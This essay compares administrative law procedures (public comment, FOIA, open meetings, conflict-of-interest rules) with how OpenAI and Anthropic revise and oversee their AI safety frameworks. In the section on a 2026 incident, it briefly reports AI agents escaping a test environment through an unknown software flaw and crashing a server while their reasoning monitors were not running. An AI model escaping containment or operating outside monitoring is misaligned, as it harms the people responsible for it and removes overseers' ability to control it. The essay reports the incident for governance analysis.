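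Courts accept the exception more readily in a real emergency than in one that somebody could have avoided. After the attacks of September 2001, federal agencies issued rules without comment that let them revoke the licences of pilots they judged a security risk, and in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) the federal appeals court in Washington accepted their reasons for skipping comment. The same court rejected the exception in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) skipped comment on a rule that let an engine maker pay penalties and keep selling engines that broke an emissions limit. The company had known about the limit for years, and the judges did not consider its failure to meet it an emergency. An AI company that cites a rival's next release as its reason for haste is in a similar position to the engine maker, since it chose to compete.

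Agencies often issue rules without proposing them first. In a 1998 report, GAO put the total at more than 4,000 regulatory actions a year, and about half of the final actions it counted for 1997 were published without a proposal. Many were trivial, such as changes to the opening times of a bridge. GAO's 2012 count is more informative because it separated out major rules. Between 2003 and 2010, agencies published about 35% of major rules and 44% of the rest without a proposal. Among the rules without a proposal, they cited good cause for 77% of the major ones and 61% of the others. In an April 2025 memorandum, the president told agencies to rely on the good cause exception when they repealed rules they considered unlawful.

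Agencies that skip public comment before issuing a rule often invite it afterwards. GAO examined 123 major rules issued without a proposal and found that agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but never responded to the comments on 26 of those 77. In 1983, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had warned that an agency is less likely to reconsider its basic choices once a rule is out, and may not be able to undo the rule's effects even if it does.

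### Who comments, and what changes

Anyone may comment on a draft rule, but most comments come from businesses. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses and their associations sent about 57% of the comments, and public interest groups about 6%. The study compared what commenters had asked for with how the rules changed between draft and final versions. Agencies tended to move in the direction that business commenters wanted, and more so when businesses sent a larger share of the comments. Other commenters had no comparable influence. Most of these rules attracted little public attention, so the pattern may be weaker for rules that make the news.

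Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found an even greater imbalance in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), which studied 90 EPA standards for toxic air pollutants. Industry sent about 81% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. Even before the EPA published a draft, industry had been in touch with it more than a hundred times as often as public interest groups had. Most of the significant changes between draft and final rule weakened the standard. The people these rules protect, who live downwind of factories, are scattered and mostly unaware of the proceeding, as are the people a dangerous AI model might harm.

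Public comment still has some use. The EPA had to put industry's letters and records of its meetings in a public file, and the three researchers could measure the imbalance only because that file existed. Nobody can measure the advice an AI company receives before it changes its safety framework in the same way.

### Does the procedure stop agencies from acting?

The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that rulemaking had "ossified" as courts demanded increasingly thorough explanations and Congress and the White House required more and more analyses. He said agencies responded by writing fewer rules, leaving outdated ones in place and turning to informal guidance. The passive-restraint rule at issue in *State Farm* fits his description. The Department of Transportation first formally proposed such a rule in 1969 and was still issuing a new version in 1984.

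Yackee and Yackee tested the claim in 2010 with data on all federal agencies that wrote rules between 1983 and 2006. If McGarity were right, agencies facing more procedural constraints should have produced fewer rules, and more slowly. The results mostly contradicted this. Agencies issued plenty of rules fairly quickly, and procedural constraints seemed, if anything, to speed them up, although this effect faded or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time.

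Those data cannot settle the matter, because they mix a few bitterly contested rules with thousands of routine ones and omit rules that agencies were deterred from proposing. Pierce, the administrative law scholar, raised a similar objection to a later paper by the same pair. A binding safety threshold for frontier AI would be one of the contested rules. McGarity's worry therefore applies more strongly to AI thresholds than the averages suggest, and a comment process for them should include a deadline.

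### How OpenAI changes its frameworks

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 without circulating a draft for public comment. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI thanked external researchers and industry peers for their insights but did not name them or publish their advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designate then decides, and also appoints the group's members.

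The new version was stricter in some respects. OpenAI would now write a report on the safeguards for each model that reached a dangerous level, and a model at the "Critical" level would need safeguards during development as well as before release. The new version was looser in others. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar ones, provided that OpenAI announced the change and remained more protective than the rival. Finally, it dropped persuasion from the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

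OpenAI listed twelve key changes in an appendix. Steven Adler, the former employee, pointed out that the list omitted another change: OpenAI had narrowed its earlier commitment to test versions of a model that had received extra training for a dangerous task. If an agency left such a change out of its proposal, a court could strike down the rule.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 did not replace the older document, which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach. The new framework is enforceable in California, but it omits the older document's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, as Not For Private Gain points out. It also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases outside the company.

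A public process led OpenAI to cover a risk it had dropped on its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a risk that companies must assess. Independent experts wrote that code over about nine months in 2024 and 2025, publishing three drafts and taking comments from nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. OpenAI's treatment of the risk is still thin. The company calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers of severity and expects to rely on monitoring after release instead of tests beforehand.

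OpenAI's lawyers run the process for changing its Frontier Governance Framework and present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "for oversight". The company publishes the changes and its justification within 30 days after the update, the limit set by California law. An agency's 30-day period instead runs from a rule's publication to the date it takes effect. OpenAI also owes the attorneys general advance notice of certain corporate changes, but that notice gives the public no chance to object to a new safety threshold.

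OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had promised to review the document at least once a year, yet in September the text was 17 months old and still described the company as it was before the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it intends to involve external organisations, but did not specify which ones, or whether they would see a draft while OpenAI could still change it.

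### How Anthropic changes its policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was the ninth version since September 2023. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so the trust has no veto. Anthropic promises to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

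Anthropic keeps a better record of its changes than OpenAI. It has posted marked-up copies of several revisions and publishes reasons for each. When it issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it admitted several lapses under the old policy, such as finishing one round of dangerous-capability tests three days late. The new version extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, which Anthropic said would help avoid rushed work.

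A small revision to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows why advance notice would be useful. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already didn't require protection against insiders working for sophisticated state attackers, and the revision extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users getting past a model's safeguards, rather than an employee stealing the model, and that few employees could manage such a theft. That may be right, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under this standard eight days later. It had relaxed a requirement just before having to meet it, and no outsider had a chance to question the argument first.

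The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have shown that their safety measures are strong. A new roadmap sets safety goals that Anthropic describes as public targets, not "hard commitments".

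In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its reasons for thinking the benefits of its models justify the risks. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important details from the public copy. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to approve reviewers and request further reviews. In July, Anthropic narrowed internal access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200.

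Outsiders commented only after version 3.0 took effect. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Other readers found it hard to tell whether a threshold for AI that compressed two years of progress into one meant doubling the progress of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified this wording and one other point in version 3.1, and noted that neither change significantly altered the substance. This is the pattern ACUS had described, in which late comments improve the wording but do not change the basic choice.

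### The case for revising quickly

Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. They can now browse the web, run code and work through long tasks without help. Anthropic (2026) argues that a policy about risks that do not yet exist has to change as those risks appear. Testing methods also change quickly. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology, but by the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available. If a company had to take public comment before replacing an outdated test, it might rely for months on a test it knew was poor.

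In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the first signs of Astra's abilities, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. Few people would want it to wait 60 days for public comments before taking such steps. An agency in the same position could plausibly claim good cause to skip the comment period.

The argument is much weaker for changes like version 3.0. Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its unilateral commitment was that a company that paused alone might leave the field to less careful rivals. The policy concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic had time to publish a draft and answer objections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, explains that one original goal was to force companies to work urgently on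 safeguards by declaring in advance that a model would be unsafe without them. A company is under less of that pressure if it can withdraw the declaration without notice.

A voluntary comment period would still be weaker than an agency's, because no court would make the company respond to the comments. But a public list of unanswered objections would give the board, the trust and journalists something specific to ask about.

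### Sixty days against twenty-five

The table assumes that an agency began notice and comment on the release of Astra the day OpenAI announced that the model might be dangerous. It also assumes that the agency needed only 60 days to read and answer the comments, which is fast.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Where the agency would be |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | Publishes proposed conditions for release; comment opens |
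| 18 August | Announced stricter safeguards and a rewrite of its framework | Day 11 of comment |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run | Day 21 |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and described its safeguards for release | Day 25 |
| 6 October | | Comment closes |
| 5 December | | Publishes its answers and the final conditions |
| 4 January 2027 | | The conditions take effect |

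OpenAI released Astra in the autumn, before the agency's conditions could have applied. Commenters would also have spent the first weeks discussing out-of-date facts. When OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, it did not yet know how capable the model was. It explained on 1 September that it had run further evaluations and gathered more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The most useful evidence, such as which protected systems Astra could break into, could not safely go in a public file. A few qualified outsiders with access to the confidential results, more like the parties in a licence hearing, could have reviewed the evidence much faster.

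The question of what safeguards a Critical model should have was different. OpenAI had promised in April 2025 to answer it before any of its models reached that level, and nearly 16 months passed before the announcement about Astra. Three consecutive 150-day proceedings like the one in the table would have fitted into that time, and none would have required secret test results. A rule that took four years, the average in GAO's sample, would not have been ready, so the agency would have needed a deadline. But commenters can find faults in a general threshold quickly. Anthropic corrected its ambiguous threshold 37 days after publishing version 3.0, so a 60-day comment period would probably have caught the mistake before the policy took effect.

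## Can outsiders obtain the records?

Outsiders can judge whether a decision fits the evidence only if they can see the evidence. In the United States they can request it from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Suppose that a woman who lives near a proposed reactor wants to read the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff's assessment of what a severe accident would do to nearby towns. The NRC posts many of its licensing documents online, so she looks there first. If she can't find the assessment, she makes a FOIA request:

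1. She writes to the agency and describes the record well enough for its staff to find it. FOIA covers "any person", so she doesn't have to be a citizen or say why she wants it.
2. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release the record, plus up to ten more in unusual circumstances, such as a search of several offices.
3. If the agency withholds anything, it has to tell her why, and she has at least 90 days to appeal to a more senior official. The agency then has another 20 working days to answer.
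4. If the appeal fails, she can sue in federal court. She can also sue without appealing if the agency misses its first deadline.

Judges are stricter with agencies in records cases than when they review a rule. They decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, the agency has to prove that it does, and a judge can read the record in private. They still tend to defer to officials on classified material. The agency usually has to give the court a list of what it withheld and why, so the requester at least learns what exists.

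### What the agency would black out

The NRC would probably rely on four of FOIA's nine exemptions. The table's last column gives each one's share of all exemptions agencies cited in the year to September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026).

| Exemption | What it might cover in the assessment | Main limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: classified information | How a saboteur could cause the accident | Officials must have classified it properly | 0.21% |
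| 3: another statute forbids release | Details of the plant's guards and barriers, which the Atomic Energy Act protects | The other statute must leave officials little or no choice | 7.11% |
| 4: trade secrets and confidential business information | The reactor designer's test data | The information must come from outside the government | 0.68% |
| 5: internal deliberation and legal advice | Staff drafts and recommendations | Does not cover the final decision or the reasons the agency adopted | 6.03% |

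Most of the rest concern personal privacy or police methods. Since 2016 an agency has generally had to foresee actual harm from disclosure before it uses an exemption, and it must release whatever it can separate from the protected parts. In 2025 agencies released something in 94% of the requests they decided on the merits, but about four-fifths of those releases had parts withheld.

Exemption 5 can keep staff warnings from outsiders. In 2013 staff at two federal wildlife agencies drafted opinions concluding that a proposed rule on power plants' cooling water would probably jeopardise endangered species. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then changed the rule, and the final opinions found no such danger. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the drafts, but the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) that Exemption 5 protected them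 because the agencies had not yet settled their view. The Court reasoned that officials write more candidly if they know their drafts will stay private. But this secrecy also means that outsiders may never learn how seriously the staff disagreed.

Exemption 4 is a bigger obstacle for AI, because companies hold most of the evidence about their models. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which wrote safety reports on its members' plants and shared them with the NRC on condition that they stayed confidential. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked for the reports. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington let the NRC refuse, reasoning that the industry might stop volunteering such reports if the public could read them. The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in 2019, when it dropped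 a requirement to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

An AI company that gives its test results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is in much the same position as the utilities. A FOIA request for those results would probably fail, and some state AI laws also keep companies' incident reports out of public records.

### How long it takes

Agencies had 339,671 overdue FOIA requests at the end of September 2025, 27% more than a year earlier. Simple requests took 49 days on average. Most requests for a long technical assessment would count as complex, and a quarter of complex requests took more than 100 days. Complex requests at the Defense Department averaged 199.7 days in the previous year, according to Blutstein (2025) in *FOIA News*. Appeals across the government took 94 days on average.

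Staff cuts are probably part of the reason. Twenty-five large departments and agencies lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff between 2024 and 2025 while their backlogs grew by 27%, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by OGIS, the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes. But these totals are a poor guide to a small technical agency, because the Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests and held half the backlog, while 72 of the 117 agencies had fewer than 100 overdue requests each.

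Even an agency that answers on time would be too slow to inform a release decision. Someone who requested a federal assessment of Astra on 7 August 2026, the day of OpenAI's first warning, could have expected an answer by 4 September, three days after the company described its safeguards for the release. FOIA lets people ask for faster treatment if a delay could threaten someone's life, or if a journalist urgently needs to inform the public, but agencies took 25 days on average just to decide whether to grant it. FOIA is therefore mainly useful for examining a decision afterwards, or for obtaining a general standard well before anyone has to apply it.

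### Open meetings

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires agencies headed by several presidential appointees, such as the NRC, to announce their meetings, normally a week ahead, and let the public watch. They can close a meeting for ten listed reasons, most of them similar to FOIA's exemptions, but none covers internal deliberation. So in *Common Cause v. NRC* (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could not routinely close its budget discussions just to protect the commissioners' candour.

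Officials can avoid the Sunshine Act's open-meeting rules by not meeting. NRC commissioners often vote in writing instead, although the agency then generally publishes each commissioner's vote and comments. A mission board could easily publish its members' votes and comments too. The Act also doesn't apply to an agency with a single head, such as the EPA.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers committees of outside experts who advise the government. They must announce their meetings, usually hold them in public, and keep minutes that anyone can read. One such committee, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews reactor applications and sends the commissioners its opinion in a public letter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also advises on major risks, but because it advises a company, outsiders have no right to see its recommendations.

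### The European rules

EU citizens and residents can request documents from the European Commission under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission has 15 working days to respond, which it can double in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court.

Unlike FOIA, the regulation requires the Commission to release documents covered by the exceptions for commercial interests, investigations or internal deliberations if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In 2019, applicants used this kind of argument to win access to unpublished toxicity and cancer studies of the weedkiller glyphosate, which the European Food Safety Authority had withheld to protect the manufacturers. EU law treats disclosure of information about emissions into the environment as an overriding public interest, and the General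 Court held that the studies contained such information. No law gives the same status to tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon.

Article 78 of the AI Act, however, obliges the Commission and national authorities to keep confidential the trade secrets, source code and security information they obtain while enforcing the Act. The article does not repeal the access regulation, so an applicant could still argue that the public interest in disclosure outweighs a company's commercial interests. But EU courts generally presume that releasing papers from an open investigation would harm it, so a request would probably fail until the Commission had closed the case.

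### The same request to a mission board

Suppose the woman now asks OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for its assessment of Astra, and the LTBT for its advice on Anthropic's latest model. Neither has to reply. FOIA covers federal agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that it did not cover even the data of federally funded private researchers, because no agency had obtained the data.

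What anyone can get depends on who is asking:

| Who asks | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The Foundation's tax returns and whatever OpenAI publishes | Securities filings and whatever Anthropic publishes |
| A stockholder with a proper purpose | Minutes and board papers of the operating company, but not of the Foundation | Minutes and board papers of the company, but not of the trust |
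| A state attorney general | Papers of the Foundation, as a charity, and papers relevant to an investigation | Papers relevant to an investigation |

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives stockholders a right to inspect a company's records. After listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people in 2015, a stockholder used it to obtain the board's minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety. Boeing stockholders obtained more than 600,000 pages, including internal emails, after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

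In March 2025 Delaware's legislature limited the right mainly to formal records, such as charters, recent financial statements, board and committee minutes, and the papers directors received for their decisions. Stockholders can obtain other records, such as emails, only in narrow circumstances, for instance if the company kept no minutes or they can show a compelling need. So the Blue Bell stockholder would probably still get the minutes, but the Boeing stockholders would get much less.

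Anyone can now buy Anthropic stock, which closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). But to inspect the company's records, a stockholder must have a proper purpose, meaning one related to their interest as an investor. In 1969 Charles Pillsbury bought 100 shares in Honeywell, a Delaware company, because he objected to its making bombs for the Vietnam War. Minnesota's Supreme Court refused him the company's records in 1971, finding that his concern was political and that he had no real interest in the value of his shares. A stockholder in a public benefit corporation might reasonably argue that the public benefit is part of what they invested in, but that argument is untested.

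Stockholders' right to inspect records also covers less of OpenAI's safety oversight than of Anthropic's. A stockholder could ask for the minutes of Anthropic's safety and risk committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so investors in the operating company could see only what reached that company's board.

Insiders' access has limits too. Delaware law gives directors a broad right to inspect their company's records, but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano of the SSC are only observers on the operating company's board, so their access depends on contracts. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's trust agreement as it stood in 2023 let the company withhold information from the trustees to protect customer confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

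Charities must give their annual federal tax returns to anyone who asks. These list directors, pay, grants and the organisation's mission. The OpenAI nonprofit's mission statement has changed six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*), and the latest version drops the word "safely". But with the usual extension, a charity can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, and the return need not describe any decision about an AI model. The LTBT is not a charity and files no such return.

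Attorneys general have much stronger powers. California's, for example, can require a charity to produce documents and answer questions. But the public doesn't automatically see what they collect, because state records laws usually protect investigators' files.

### What Anthropic's listing disclosed

For three years outsiders could not read the trust agreement for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms nobody outside knew. On 7 October 2026 loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement mattered because it might have required the trust to choose directors in a certain way.

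Anthropic filed the trust agreement on 26 October with its registration statement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The inventory includes a stockholders' agreement but does not mention a voting agreement. The stockholders' agreement may have replaced it, since a private company's voting agreement usually ends when the company goes public.

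The filing let outsiders answer some old questions. Within two days, Mowshowitz could explain who can overrule the trust. The exhibits also showed that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, and KSL found a plan for the board to move to staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left. Anthropic could have published much of this years earlier. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, publishes its trust agreement, including the rules for appointing and removing trustees.

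Securities law also has gaps. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy, although investors can sue over serious misstatements. Companies can black out terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors, and Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. Above all, the law protects people who buy shares. Mowshowitz noted that the filing only briefly mentions the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and thought it played down the danger.

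### What is still hidden

OpenAI has no listed shares, so its most important governance documents remain private:

| Unpublished record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit board's written consent on the SSC | Which actions the committee may review or stop |
| The contract terms on "safety and security" | When the committee has a right of approval, and when directors must ignore stockholders' interests |
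| The committee's minutes and its requests for delay | Why it delayed some models and approved others |

Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI may go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would probably require OpenAI to file the contract as a material agreement, but might not require it to file the written consent, which is the Foundation's own document.

OpenAI could disclose some of this earlier in its first annual report on its mission. Delaware law only requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public benefit to its stockholders every two years, but OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires a public report each year. The first was due around late October 2026, and OpenAI appears not to have published it by early December. Not For Private Gain has asked that the report explain what staff and money the committee has, how it learned of safety incidents, and whether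 its rights would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI could still publish a report that covers none of these.

### When secrecy protects people

The best argument for secrecy is that some safety records would help an attacker. A report on a model like Astra might contain the prompts that defeated its safeguards, or describe unfixed flaws in common software. A single malicious reader could cause the harm the testers were trying to prevent, and no one can take back a published document.

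Glen Milner, who lived near a naval weapons depot in Washington State, asked the Navy for maps showing how far an accidental explosion would reach. The Navy refused, arguing that the maps would help someone attack the base. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that the exemption the Navy had used covered only personnel matters. Congress responded by letting the Defense Department withhold such information if the public interest in releasing it does not outweigh the danger. This is a sensible test, because the same maps could guide an attacker and tell neighbours whether their homes were in range.

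Peter Swire, a law professor, argued in 2004 that secrecy works best for a defence that attackers rarely encounter, and poorly when they can try repeatedly and share what they learn. This suggests that an AI company has more reason to keep some safeguards secret than others. Anyone with an account can test a public model's refusals thousands of times, so attackers will find many of the weaknesses even if the company keeps them secret. A thief who wants the model's weights may get only one attempt, so the layout of the defences protecting them is worth hiding.

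Officials who decide which records to withhold may also be embarrassed by what the records show. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force withheld its accident report, saying the flight had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this argument in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report. The families obtained the report around 2000 and found evidence of poor maintenance but little about the equipment. An independent reviewer with the right clearance could have quickly discovered this.

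### A sealed version and a public summary

One compromise is to let a trusted outsider read everything and give the public a summary. A version of this applies to US chemical plants, which since 1999 have had to file plans describing the worst accident they could cause. The FBI feared that terrorists would use an online database of these scenarios to choose targets, so the government put the scenarios in federal reading rooms. Visitors must show identification and may take notes but not copies. They can read about up to ten plants a month, besides those near their home or workplace. The rest of each plan is more widely available. This lets neighbours find out about their own risk but makes it hard for a terrorist to compile a national list.

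Outside scrutiny fails if the body that holds the records can refuse access. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California group, challenged an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of a terrorist attack on stored reactor fuel. The NRC withheld sensitive parts of the analysis and refused a closed hearing at which the group could contest them. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011. In other cases the NRC lets opponents of a licence see protected material if they pass a background check and show that they need it.

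AI companies have begun to try something similar. Anthropic has had outsiders review some of its Risk Reports, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as committing it to embedded evaluators too. These schemes give outsiders far more access than FOIA would, but they are voluntary and mostly cover the models. An assessor who finds that a monitoring system failed might not learn whether anyone told the SSC.

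The Hugging Face attack gives a way to test how much a summary could safely include:

| Record | Would it help an attacker? | What a summary could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown software flaw that the models used to escape | Yes, until someone fixes it | That a flaw existed and when OpenAI fixed it |
| The failure to run monitors of the models' written reasoning during these tests | Perhaps, until OpenAI corrects it | The failure, once corrected |
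| The responders' advice on 27 June that stopping the test "was not required" | No | All of it, without names |
| The decision to resume tests on 7 July, three days after the agents crashed a server | No | All of it, with the reasons |
| What the SSC knew, and when | No | All of it |

Most of these facts are now public, largely because OpenAI disclosed them after the attack. What the SSC knew is still not public, though it would not help an attacker.

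## Do the deciders stand to gain, and who can remove them?

Even complete records rarely show whether someone approved a risky decision because they would profit from it or because they feared losing their job if they refused. US law keeps officials out of decisions that affect their own finances. Until June 2026, it also protected the heads of many agencies from dismissal without good cause. Mission boards mostly write their own rules on conflicts of interest and dismissal.

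### What federal officials may not do

A federal criminal law (18 U.S.C. 208) bars executive branch officials from taking a substantial personal part in a matter that affects their own finances. Giving advice counts as taking part, and an official can break the law without taking a bribe or making a bad decision. The law also covers the finances of the official's spouse and minor children, of any organisation the official serves as a director, trustee or employee, and of any employer with whom the official is discussing a job. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the breach was wilful.

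Suppose that an official has to advise on a federal contract with a listed AI company and owns shares in it. There are several ways to stay within the law:

1. Keep only a small holding. Ethics regulations have long exempted listed shares worth up to $15,000 in the companies directly involved, as well as diversified mutual funds.
2. Step aside and leave the contract to colleagues.
3. Sell the shares. An official who sells in order to comply can postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds.
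4. Get a waiver. Whoever appointed the official can grant one in writing, after full disclosure, by finding that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the official's work.

Agencies can set stricter rules on stock ownership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bars its commissioners, their spouses and their minor children from owning any shares in companies on a list that includes reactor operators.

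Senior officials also file a yearly public report of their assets, valued in broad bands, and must report most share trades within 45 days. They must tell their ethics office within three working days of starting to negotiate for a private job. After leaving, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they handled, such as a particular reactor licence, and for a year they may not lobby their old agency. But a former NRC commissioner can start work at a reactor operator the day after leaving office and advise it in private. The European Commission, by contrast, can forbid its former officials, including those from its AI Office, to take a job within two years of leaving if the job relates to their recent work and conflicts with the Commission's interests.

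### The Sacks waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while still working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. He was a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days a year, and was subject to section 208. The White House gave him two waivers that year, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of investments in that industry, at least $85 million of which was his own.

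The White House reasoned that Sacks's remaining holdings were a small part of his wealth. That is a weak test for very rich officials, because one per cent of a $500 million fortune is $5 million, more than 300 times what another official could hold under the $15,000 exemption. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, and reported that the waivers did not give the investments' value. A spokeswoman for Sacks said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

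The waivers show how much discretion section 208 gives the appointing official, who in this case worked for the same President as Sacks. But the law also lets anyone request a copy of a waiver, so reporters could compare the White House's reasoning with what they knew of his investments. AI companies have to disclose less. Nasdaq requires a listed company to disclose within four business days any waiver of its code of conduct for a director or executive. That rule now covers Anthropic's directors but not the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and it does not cover OpenAI, which has no listed shares.

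Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who could see it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when they had to disclose how they were paid. Participants discounted the advice too little to make up for this. Guessing the value of coins is very different from licensing a reactor, but the result is a reason to prefer that officials with a conflict step aside.

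### What private law counts as a conflict

Directors of a Delaware company must be loyal to it. A deal with a director on both sides, such as a director selling the company a building, is generally safe from challenge if the other directors approve it knowing the facts, disinterested stockholders approve it, or it is fair to the company.

These rules protect stockholders from directors but do little for anyone else, because Delaware law doesn't treat a benefit that all stockholders share as a conflict. A director who would make a fortune from the rise in share price after a model's release still counts as disinterested. Under the statute on public benefit corporations (PBCs), owning shares likewise does not by itself give a director a conflict when the board balances profit against the public benefit.

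Anthropic's seven co-founders, two of whom sit on the board, each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the closing price on 20 November, each holding was worth about $21 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them about $4 billion. In an ordinary company, owning shares gives directors a good reason to look after investors' money, but this matters less when the worst result of a decision would fall on people who own no shares.

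To limit conflicts of interest, California allows at most 49% of a charity's directors to be people the charity has paid for other work in the past year, or their close relatives. This limit would do little at the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so the limit probably does not apply to it directly. The limit's wording also covers only pay from the charity itself, so it would not count a director who earned a salary from the charity's for-profit subsidiary, or whose own business bought from it.

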